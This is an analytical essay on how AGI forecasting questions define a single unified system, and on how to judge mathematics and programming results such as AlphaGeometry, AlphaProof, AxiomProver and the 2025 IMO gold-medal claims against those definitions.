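The first writer answered that the point of having four such different tests is that one unified system must pass them all. They took this to mean a system not trained only for those tests, and thought it would have to be general enough to do many other tasks. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* had similarly argued that a system would need some kind of impressive general intelligence to succeed in such different areas.

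The critic said that the text doesn't exclude training for the tests. Developers can train one neural network to do several tasks with the same weights, so there are no separate sub-systems to object to. For example, somebody could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT problems, WinoGrande and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting model could explain its answers and describe what it saw in the game. It might also be good at similar tasks, but the critic expected fine-tuning to make it worse at dissimilar ones.

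The wording mostly supports the critic. The definition restricts how a developer assembles the system and hardly addresses how they train it. The phrase that best supports the other side is "applicable to many problems", since a network that could do only four kinds of task is arguably applicable to few. A judge might reject a very narrow network on those grounds, but would have little guidance, because the definition doesn't include a fifth test or specify how many problems count as "many".

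The critic's example is less convincing as a narrow system because GPT-5 is already a general-purpose model. After some fine-tuning on puzzles and a video game, it could probably still translate a letter or plan a holiday. A better example would be the network trained only on algebra, one video game and pronoun riddles. However, that network would also have to pass the Turing test, which the critic left out of the example and agreed is not a narrow task. Training a network to talk convincingly with strangers about any topic they raise is very close to training a general language model.

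The first writer may be right that the winner would have fairly wide abilities, but the Turing test does more to ensure this than the word "unified". How wide those abilities must be depends on the judges. A fairly narrow system could pass if they accept one that poses as a marooned teenager and changes the subject, but probably not if they ask hard questions on many subjects.

The first writer eventually accepted the point about wording but said that nobody seemed to be training a system this way. This is a reasonable argument about probability, because the loophole can distort the result only if someone uses it. The critic thought a laboratory might do so for publicity.

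### How the weak AGI question resolves

The question can resolve if someone directly demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if developers make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them. The second route helps when a company doesn't run an old test, but it relies on developers who have an interest in the answer. A bettor on Manifold, objecting to a market that relied on industry experts, compared it to asking car salesmen how good a car is. The comparison applies even better to a developer describing its own system, and the word "credible" is the question's only protection against a biased statement.

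If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" decide by majority vote. For example, a majority of the three would decide whether four fine-tuned copies count as "unified". Metaculus's administrators would presumably carry out the ruling. The procedure doesn't provide for replacing the author, although the question could remain open for many decades after his death.

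The resolution date is the first date on which the system and its capabilities were publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. If a company describes a system in a paper in May, and the panel rules in November that it meets all the criteria, the question resolves to May. The question can therefore still be open to forecasts after the date to which it eventually resolves.

### The strong AGI question

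The strong AGI question has the same structure but harder tests. The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies an older version of the question's text. In that version, the tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", rather than easy for a typical graduate.

The Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial, meaning that judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions designed to favour the human participants. Participants can send images and audio as well as text. A persona would help a machine much less here, because two hours of hard questions would probably reveal what it was hiding. The wording requires the system to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

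The system must also build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from instructions written for people. It can do so "when equipped with appropriate actuators", meaning a robot body. This is the clearest permission for outside equipment in either question. But if the robot's manufacturer supplies a separate neural network to control the fingers, a judge has to decide whether that network counts as equipment or as a specialized sub-system.

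The other two tests are benchmarks. One, usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the system must average at least 90%. The other, APPS, has programming problems, and the system must solve at least 90% of those at the level of a job interview. It gets one answer per problem, so testers can't generate several answers and count the best. It's less clear whether a scaffold would be allowed to write ten programs, test them and submit one.

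The definition of "unified" is almost identical to the one in the weak question, with model assembly in place of the video game. None of the tests has a limit on training data.

This question has also changed. The older text required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. *Forecasting AGI*, a post written in 2025, still quotes the 75% rule, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the average. A system could now score 40% in one subject and 91% in the other 56 and still average just over 90%. The old rule required some breadth. Without it, the average can hide a very weak subject, much as an ordinary average would hide GPT-5's zero for memory storage.

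The wording of both questions has also become more modest. An early version of the weak question defined "an artificial general intelligence", while later text defines only an "AI system". The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, was still open in November 2026, and its web address still contains an older title with the words "artificial general intelligence". The newer wording is more accurate because each question consists of four tests.

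Some forecasters doubt that even the strong tests would identify AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves yes if its author finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI, and traders put the probability of that at 76%. They had bet very little play money, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe. The strong tests could also identify AGI too late, since *Forecasting AGI* points out that an AI might be able to do every purely intellectual task before it can build the car.

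### The tournament version

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 people with strong forecasting records and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute that one question was when the first "unified AI system" to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of".

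| | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question | Tournament question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the Loebner Silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd set | 90% average on MMLU | "High competency" in diverse fields |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level APPS problems | "High competency" on interview-level APPS problems |
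| Game or robot | *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms, under 100 hours | Assembly of a model car | *Montezuma's Revenge*, 100 hours or less |

The tournament's question replaces the strong AGI question's model car task with the video game task from the weak AGI question, so software alone could meet its requirements. People sometimes treat the tournament's question and the strong AGI question as the same, but some of the difference between their forecasts may reflect what people expect of robots.

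A later Metaculus question drops the list of separate tests. Its writer offered it as a clearer definition of AGI, and it requires only that an AI pass a Turing test of at least two hours. All the judges must be experts on how AI systems fail, and at least half of them must find the AI more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The question doesn't define "unified", and there is less need to, because the same judges can ask about algebra, pronouns and video games in a single conversation. A bundle of programs could still pass, but its developers would have to prepare for anything the judges might ask.

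## Judging purpose-built systems: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and their successors

To apply a single-system requirement to a result, a judge has to know how the system works. Mathematics has some of the best-documented cases, because Google DeepMind has published detailed accounts of its olympiad systems. The first, AlphaGeometry, proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts: a symbolic engine that works out what follows from a diagram, and a small language model that suggests what to add to the diagram.

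### How AlphaGeometry works

The engine starts with the facts given in a problem and applies fixed rules of the form "if X, then Y". For example, if two lines are perpendicular to a third, they are parallel. Each new fact can trigger more rules, and the engine continues until it has proved the goal or can't deduce anything else.

It also does algebra with angles, ratios and lengths. It stores the direction of each line as an angle from the horizontal, so the statement that two angles are equal becomes a linear equation. Ratios become linear if one takes logarithms:

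AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

The engine then combines all these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. For instance, it can deduce that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c.

This isn't enough for many olympiad problems, because their proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. A simple example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. Once the midpoint D of BC is added, the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, and the result follows. But one could add infinitely many points, and the engine has no way to choose between them.

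The language model makes that choice. It has 151 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has, and a vocabulary of only 757 symbols. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch only on geometry, so it can't read a problem in English or do tasks outside geometry.

Hardly any human geometry proofs existed in a form a computer could check, so the researchers generated their own. They created nearly a billion random sets of premises and had the engine deduce whatever it could from each. For each deduced fact, a program worked backwards to find the smallest set of premises the proof needed. Some proofs used a point that didn't appear in the theorem's statement, and the researchers wanted these as examples of useful points to add. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved an added point. The model first trained on all 100 million,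 then trained further on the 9 million.

AlphaGeometry's engine first tries to solve a problem alone. If it fails, the language model adds one element to the diagram, such as a point that completes a parallelogram, and the engine tries again. The two alternate for up to 16 rounds, and the program keeps up to 512 of the most promising series of additions at a time.

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from IMOs since 2000, and it solved 25. The best earlier program had solved 10. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 without the language model, and 15 when GPT-4 replaced that model in suggesting points to add to the diagrams. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs in English.

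The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of these problems and the average silver medallist 22.9. The comparison with AlphaGeometry is rough because the researchers converted people's marks into fractions of a problem, so 4 points out of 7 counted as 0.57, whereas AlphaGeometry got either 0 or 1 on each problem. The test also left out about a quarter of the eligible geometry problems because AlphaGeometry's notation couldn't express them.

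### Getting a similar score without a neural network

The best earlier program used Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. The method gives every point coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't produce a proof that people can easily read.

Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method and solved 15 of the 30 problems, not the 10 previously reported. It solved 14 of them within five seconds each on a laptop. Counting a problem as solved if either system succeeded, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 problems without a neural network. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

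In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a much faster engine and solved 25 problems with it just by adding points at random. Their full program, HAGeo, prioritizes points that look useful, such as a point where three lines meet, and solved 28. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs relied on an unjustified assumption that three points lie on a line, which would reduce AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

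| Solver | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, proofs in English | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, as rerun by Sinha and colleagues | 15 |
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (24 after correction) |
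| Faster engine with random points | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

A forecaster who took AlphaGeometry's score as evidence that neural networks had become inventive should have become much less confident of that after seeing the result with random points. The score seems to be better evidence about olympiad geometry, which is unusually well suited to fast mechanical search, than about AI in general.

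The test also overstates how well such search works. Duan and colleagues judged most of the 30 problems to be fairly easy and built a harder set of 409. HAGeo solved 64% of these, adding points at random solved 50%, and AlphaGeometry solved 43%, though with a much narrower search than Trinh and colleagues had used. HAGeo solved only one of the 22 hardest problems, with about 2,000 attempts at each.

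AlphaGeometry counts as one system because its language model and engine work together on the same problems, like the two modules of AlphaZero. But its makers designed every part for geometry, so it can't meet the criteria for a question that requires a general system.

### AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGeometry's successor. AlphaGeometry2's notation can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, and its engine is more than 300 times faster. Several language models run separate searches and share the facts they prove. The system solved all 30 problems on the old test and 42 on a fuller set of 50, where the average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. OpenAI's o1 and a "thinking" version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model,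 solved none.

AlphaGeometry 2's language models use the Gemini architecture, which could mislead a judge into assuming they have a general-purpose model's abilities. The researchers trained them on about 300 million artificial geometry theorems, starting some from scratch and others from versions of Gemini already specialized in mathematics.

AlphaProof covers the rest of olympiad mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean one command at a time, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A neural network with 3 billion weights takes what remains to be proved as input, and outputs several possible commands and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will need. A search program uses this output to try different routes, and Lean checks each step.

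The network first learned from a large collection of computer code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning. A version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof lost one point for each command it used, so training favoured short proofs.

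AlphaProof can also continue to train after it has seen a problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them, updating its weights. Hubert and colleagues describe this as starting a "specialist" from the main "generalist" model.

Google DeepMind tried both systems on the IMO 2024 problems, after experts had translated the non-geometry problems into Lean. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed 500 possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then proved all three results after two to three days of extra training for each. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five students solved it.

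On the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three others. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four complete solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

### Judging the 2024 result twice

A question about whether AI will win gold at the 2024 IMO, with any machine allowed, resolves as no because 28 points is one too few. For silver, the answer depends on the exam conditions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the result as silver-medal standard, and the score does fall in that range. But the AI took several days on one problem, while students get four and a half hours for three. The silver question would therefore resolve as yes if it only mentioned the score,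 but as no if it applied the students' time limit.

If the question requires a single system, the result drops from silver to bronze, even though the proofs are the same. AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points and AlphaGeometry 2 earned the other 7. Silver in 2024 required 22 points and bronze 16, so AlphaProof would have won bronze by itself and AlphaGeometry 2 would have won no medal.

The case for counting AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 as one system is weak, because the two never worked on the same problem. Hubert and colleagues call them a "combined system", but people sent geometry problems to AlphaGeometry 2 and the rest to AlphaProof. Metaculus's definition of "unified" is meant to exclude this sort of arrangement.

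Gemini's guesses are harder to judge. A judge could reasonably treat Gemini and AlphaProof as parts of one system because they worked together on the same problems, but one who counts sets of weights would find two, since Gemini is a separate model.

The extra training is also hard to judge under a question that bans task-specific training. AlphaProof practised during the exam on variations of the problem itself, which is about as task-specific as training can be. But no engineer prepared it for that particular problem, and a student who is stuck will often try a simpler version first. Whether this counts as training or as thinking about the problem depends on the purpose of the ban. The practice seems fine if the ban is meant to stop developers from preparing for the test in advance, but probably not if the question requires one checkpoint to solve everything.

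None of this matters much for a question about general AI, since even a perfect score would have shown only that AlphaProof could do school mathematics in Lean.

### Is a general method enough?

The best defence of AlphaProof is that its learning method is general, even though the system isn't. The method comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Researchers have since used related systems to find faster ways to sort data and multiply matrices. In principle, the method could work in any subject where a computer can check the results.

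In 2024, a separate system handled geometry for AlphaProof partly because Lean's library lacked some of the definitions that olympiad geometry needs, which made many of the problems impractical even to state. A defender of AlphaProof could say that this division of labour was due to a gap in the library, not a limit on what AlphaProof could learn.

This is a good argument about what to expect in future, but it doesn't change what the existing system can do. AlphaZero's method can produce a strong chess player and a strong Go player, but each is a separately trained network, and the chess player can't play Go. A version of AlphaProof trained to design circuits would also be a new system. A question about one general system is about whether that system exists, not whether somebody could build another by the same method.

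There are also signs that the method doesn't transfer easily, even within mathematics. On past IMO problems, with extra training, AlphaProof solved 76% of those in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Trinh and colleagues similarly present AlphaGeometry as a general framework for other branches of mathematics, but list four things that somebody would have to build for each one:

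- a way to represent its objects and definitions
- a generator of random premises
- a symbolic engine
- a program that traces each result back to the premises it needs

They expect this to be difficult, because a good symbolic engine requires deep knowledge of the subject.

The computation needed to train these systems also matters, because Drexler argues that a collection of services could do the work of a general system if new services were quick to make. AlphaProof's main training used about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and translating the practice problems took another 100,000. Together that is almost 500 years on a single chip. Hubert and colleagues call this "domain-specific training" and say it is probably beyond the resources of most academic groups. If every new subject needed this much computation, a collection of such systems would adapt to new work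 very slowly.

### Seed-Prover, Aristotle and AxiomProver

Developers continued to build specialized provers after 2024. At IMO 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance entered Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, together with a separate geometry engine. They scored 30 points, enough for silver, and solved a fifth problem completely after the contest. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, solved five of the six problems, which is worth 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. It combines a search for Lean proofs, a model that plans the argument informally, and a dedicated geometry solver.

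Aristotle's score would satisfy a question that accepts any machine and allows formal proofs. A judge applying a single-system requirement would need to check whether the geometry solver works separately from the rest of Aristotle. If it does, the problem is the same as in 2024, although one company now presents the parts under one name.

AxiomProver then scored 42 out of 42 on the IMO 2026 problems, 13 points above the gold cutoff. It wrote all of its proofs in Lean, so it didn't need a special geometry notation, which makes it a better candidate for a single system than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together. But its perfect score is hardly better evidence of generality than their 28 points, because the exam covers the same four branches of school mathematics.

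This approach may also be hard to extend to other subjects. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a language model for olympiad mathematics, notes that these systems depended heavily on reliable symbolic checking, both to generate training data and to search for proofs. No existing tool checks a letter or a Turing test conversation as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

### Specialized provers and general models on the same tests

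If general models are now as good as purpose-built provers at formal mathematics, requiring generality would delay a mathematical milestone very little. Two comparisons seem at first to favour general models.

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) introduced Delta Prover, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training. Inside a scaffold built for Lean, the model writes a proof, receives Lean's error messages along with theorems that might help, and tries to repair the mistakes. If that fails, the scaffold prompts it to split the problem into smaller ones and solve each separately. Delta Prover solved one 2019 IMO problem by splitting it into 83 smaller problems, using about 330 calls to the model. With repairs alone, it had failed after 1,024 calls.

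They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems in Lean:

| System | Type | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, independent attempts | General model | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion weights) | Specialized model | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover (72 billion weights) | Specialized model | 92.2% |
| Delta Prover | General model in a Lean scaffold | 95.9% |

The most striking difference is between the two rows that use Gemini, where the same weights solved about 120 problems without the scaffold and 234 with it. Gemini apparently already had much of the necessary mathematical ability but needed help with Lean. Delta Prover is therefore hard to count as evidence for general systems, because its model is general but its scaffold is only useful for proofs in Lean.

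Delta Prover's lead over the specialized models is less impressive. The difference between 92.2% and 95.9% is only nine problems, and Zhou and colleagues took the other provers' scores from those provers' own papers. The systems also had different numbers of attempts, and an attempt might mean a whole proof for one system and a single repair for another. Hubert and colleagues later reported a higher score, 99.6%, for the specialized system AlphaProof, although they used their own corrected version of the test and far more computing power.

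The other comparison is more recent and tests the models directly. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, September 2026) splits solutions to 3,015 exercises from a textbook on mathematical analysis, the field that includes calculus, into 26,116 single steps. For each step, a model receives everything the solution has established so far and has to prove the next claim in Lean. The paper compares eight models on 280 of these steps and on the 280 complete exercises the steps came from, giving each model eight attempts per task.

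| Model | Type | Single steps | Whole exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | General | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | General | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion weights) | Specialized | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion weights) | Specialized | 39.3% | 7.1% |
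| Kimina-Prover (8 billion weights) | Specialized | 35.7% | 4.3% |

On single steps, the weakest general model scores 25 percentage points higher than the best specialized one. On whole exercises, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are clearly ahead of the best specialized prover, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are behind it. The counts of whole exercises are small. Kimi K3 solved 25 and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 20, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

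The specialized and general models in the test also differ in size and age, so the result doesn't show that general training is better than specialized training. The specialized provers have only 7 or 8 billion weights, and leading general models are usually far larger. The version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison has 671 billion weights, almost a hundred times as many as the one in ProofGap. The specialized provers date from 2025, and the general models from 2026. The test also left out AlphaProof, Aristotle, Seed-Prover and AxiomProver.

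Some details could also have favoured particular models. GPT-5.6-sol translated the steps into Lean before it took the test, so the wording may have been easier for it to work with, although reviewers checked the translations. Xie and colleagues limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. This may have hurt models that reason at length before answering, especially on whole exercises.

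A model can be called "general" and still have had special preparation. Its developers may well have trained it on Lean proofs, and readers can't tell from the scores how much of that training it had.

A fairer test would start with two copies of one general model, train only one further on Lean proofs, and give both the same scaffold and computing budget. If the specialized copy did much better, requiring generality would probably still delay formal mathematics milestones. If the two did about equally well, it would seem less likely that size and age explain the general models' advantage in ProofGap.

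## Judging claims of generality: language models at the Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI has run something close to this test in programming. In 2024 it further trained a copy of its general model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students. It later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with much less supporting software. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two. The comparison helps prepare for a harder case, the language models that reached gold-medal scores at the IMO in 2025.

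### Contest training against a newer general model

The contest system, o1-ioi, started from o1's weights. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and trained the model to answer in the format that the IOI requires. It also wrote a scaffold that split each problem into its subtasks, which earn points separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The scaffold ran these programs on test inputs the model had generated, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups with a scoring rule that OpenAI had tuned on earlier IOIs. It then submitted the most promising programs, up to the students' limit of 50 per problem.

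The procedure for o3 was much simpler. The model read each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

| System | Which programs OpenAI submitted | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | A random selection | 50 | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | Those its scaffold ranked highest | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362 |
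| o3 | Those that took the most computation | 50 | 396 |

o1-ioi's only score from the live contest was 213 points, which put it near the middle of the field. A gold medal required about 360. With 10,000 submissions it would have won gold, so it could write good enough programs but often failed to pick them out.

OpenAI also measured each change separately on Codeforces, a programming contest website that rates its participants. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, a simple filter that rejected programs failing the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full scaffold raised it to 2214. About three-quarters of the gain from specialization came from the scaffold and the rest from the training. An early version of o3 then reached 2724 without the scaffold.

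o3 had apparently learned to do some of the scaffold's work itself. When a solution was hard to check, the model often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs, a strategy nobody had written for it.

As with ProofGap, the comparison doesn't show that general training is better, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1. A copy of o3 with the same contest training and scaffold as o1-ioi might have scored even higher. The result is better evidence about timing, because a system tailored to one contest lost its lead to OpenAI's next general model within months. A forecaster might reasonably expect a single-system requirement to delay a programming milestone by one generation of models.

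The paper contrasts o3 with systems that depend on strategies people wrote for programming contests. It credits the improvement to more reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say that o3 had no training on contest problems. The claims about mathematics also leave open whether the models were trained on contest problems.

### The two gold-medal claims of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, exactly the gold cutoff. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without tools. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its own.

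Each company described one model that worked on every problem, so whether a single system did the work is much less of an issue here than in 2024, when people sent geometry to one system and everything else to another. Google's model used Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them, but these are parallel attempts at the same problem rather than the work of separate specialized systems. It is harder to judge whether each model was the one that customers could use, and whether its developers had trained it for the task.

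Neither model was generally available when its result was announced. The software developer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's statements in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, warned that the medal-winning model was experimental, that it was not the forthcoming GPT-5, and that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google said in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) that it would offer a version of its model first to mathematicians and other trusted testers, and then to paying subscribers.

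Two months later, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025), a post on Google's blog, described what subscribers had as a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Math competitions* that it tried the public Deep Think on two problems from IMO 2024, which it rated 8 and 9 for difficulty. The model failed both in all ten attempts, whereas the contest version had solved two problems rated 8 in 2025. This suggests that the public version was weaker, but two problems are a small sample, and the contest version might have failed them too.

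Google was fairly open about training. It gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning that could use more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. The IMO tests theorem-proving, so at least some of the extra reinforcement learning counts as task-specific training. The hints are equipment, since they don't change the weights. The collection of solutions could be training or equipment, because "access" might mean that the model learned from the solutions beforehand or that it could read them while it worked.

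OpenAI made a stronger claim. Wei wrote that the model reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through new methods in general-purpose reinforcement learning and by giving the model more computation to think with. Noam Brown, a colleague, added that the model wasn't specific to the IMO, unlike the systems researchers had spent years building for Go or poker. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up of the two announcements, treats this claim as the most impressive part of OpenAI's result.

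People soon read too much into OpenAI's statements. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison (2025) compared the two announcements and summarized OpenAI as claiming that its model "had not been optimized for IMO questions". But in the statements he quotes, Wei described a method and Brown described a model that could also do other things. Neither specified which problems the model was trained on. A general-purpose training method still needs problems, and those can come from olympiads.

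There is some evidence that OpenAI trained its model specifically for the Olympiad. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that, a few months before the contest, a three-person team at OpenAI bet that they could use its very difficult problems to train a model to think for hours and write proofs. If that description is accurate, the model had task-specific training, even if the method would work equally well for other subjects. But the magazine may have been loosely describing a team that used the IMO as a target. AlphaProof raised a similar issue, since its learning method was also general.

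Outsiders couldn't check either account. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone could judge the mathematics, but the proofs don't show how the models learned to write them. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed Google's answers but that its review did not cover the system, process or model. The official grading therefore doesn't make the claims about training more trustworthy.

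Google might fail a question that bans task-specific training because it disclosed such training, while OpenAI might pass because it said less about its data. A judge who treats silence as evidence that there was no such training rewards the company that discloses least. It would be fairer to rule that Google's model had task-specific training and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI's did.

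### Did the same model do anything else?

The best public evidence for OpenAI's claim came from programming. In August 2025 OpenAI entered the IOI again, and this time finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that OpenAI hadn't trained a model for the contest and had used an "ensemble" of general reasoning models. Brown said the best of these was the model that had reached gold at the IMO.

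If Brown is right, one model was very good at both written proofs and programming, which a system tailored only to olympiad mathematics wouldn't be. That is better evidence of breadth than a sixth correct proof. But the programming entry was an ensemble that included more than this model. Other models contributed programs, and Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world’s top programming competitions* mentions a strategy for choosing which solutions to submit. The ensemble's rank therefore doesn't show what the IMO model would have scored by itself. A judge who identifies a system by its weights could say that the IMO model took part in both contests, but not that it won gold in both.

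OpenAI used a similar arrangement the next month at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. According to OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, with no special scaffold, and OpenAI had trained neither for the contest. The system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them at the first attempt, while the best human team solved 11. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level and solved one problem that no university team could. Breuer presents this as a continuation of Gemini's IMO success, but "an advanced version" could be a different checkpoint from the one used at the IMO.

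Programming and mathematics are also more similar than they look. Developers can score answers in both fairly reliably, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, and AI companies have put a great deal of effort into both. A model could therefore do well in the two subjects because it was trained heavily on each. Success in a subject that its developers had neglected would be better evidence that its skill extends beyond its training.

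### Why public models did so much worse

One reason to doubt that the 2025 results came from general ability was that the general models available to the public did badly on the same exam. *MathArena* (2025), a paper from a project that tests language models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems appear, reported that the best of these models scored slightly less than 40%.

Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising, and people graded only that one. Even with this advantage, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points (about 13 of 42) and xAI's Grok-4 earned 21.4% (about 9). GPT-5, which came out after the contest, earned 38.1% (about 16). All three scored below the 19 points required for a bronze medal.

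Extra theorem-proving data could plausibly explain why a special version of Gemini scores 35 when the ordinary one scores 13. But the contest versions also had more computation and newer methods, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes. One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, hoped that GPT-5's release would help show whether OpenAI's reasoning training was task-specific. The release didn't help much, because OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 was a different model.

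The gap may have been smaller than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses a difficulty scale on which the five problems the models solved fall between 5 and 25. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. On this view, the result mostly confirmed that Deep Think could solve problems of medium difficulty. The medal cutoff also exaggerates the change, since a model that could solve five problems would look very different from one that often made a mistake in its proofs.

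### What a checking loop added

Huang and Yang (2025) soon found that the public models were capable of more than their scores suggested. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 in the same scaffold. It solved five of the six problems with each model, without web search, code or any other tool.

The scaffold works as follows:

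1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that value rigour above reaching the right answer.
2. It reviews its own work and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, with different instructions, acts as an examiner. It checks each step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. The model can review this list and remove complaints that are mistaken.
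5. It corrects the solution, which then goes back to the examiner.

The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the examiner five times and rejects it if serious errors persist. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, so their result isn't equivalent to one a student gets in a single sitting.

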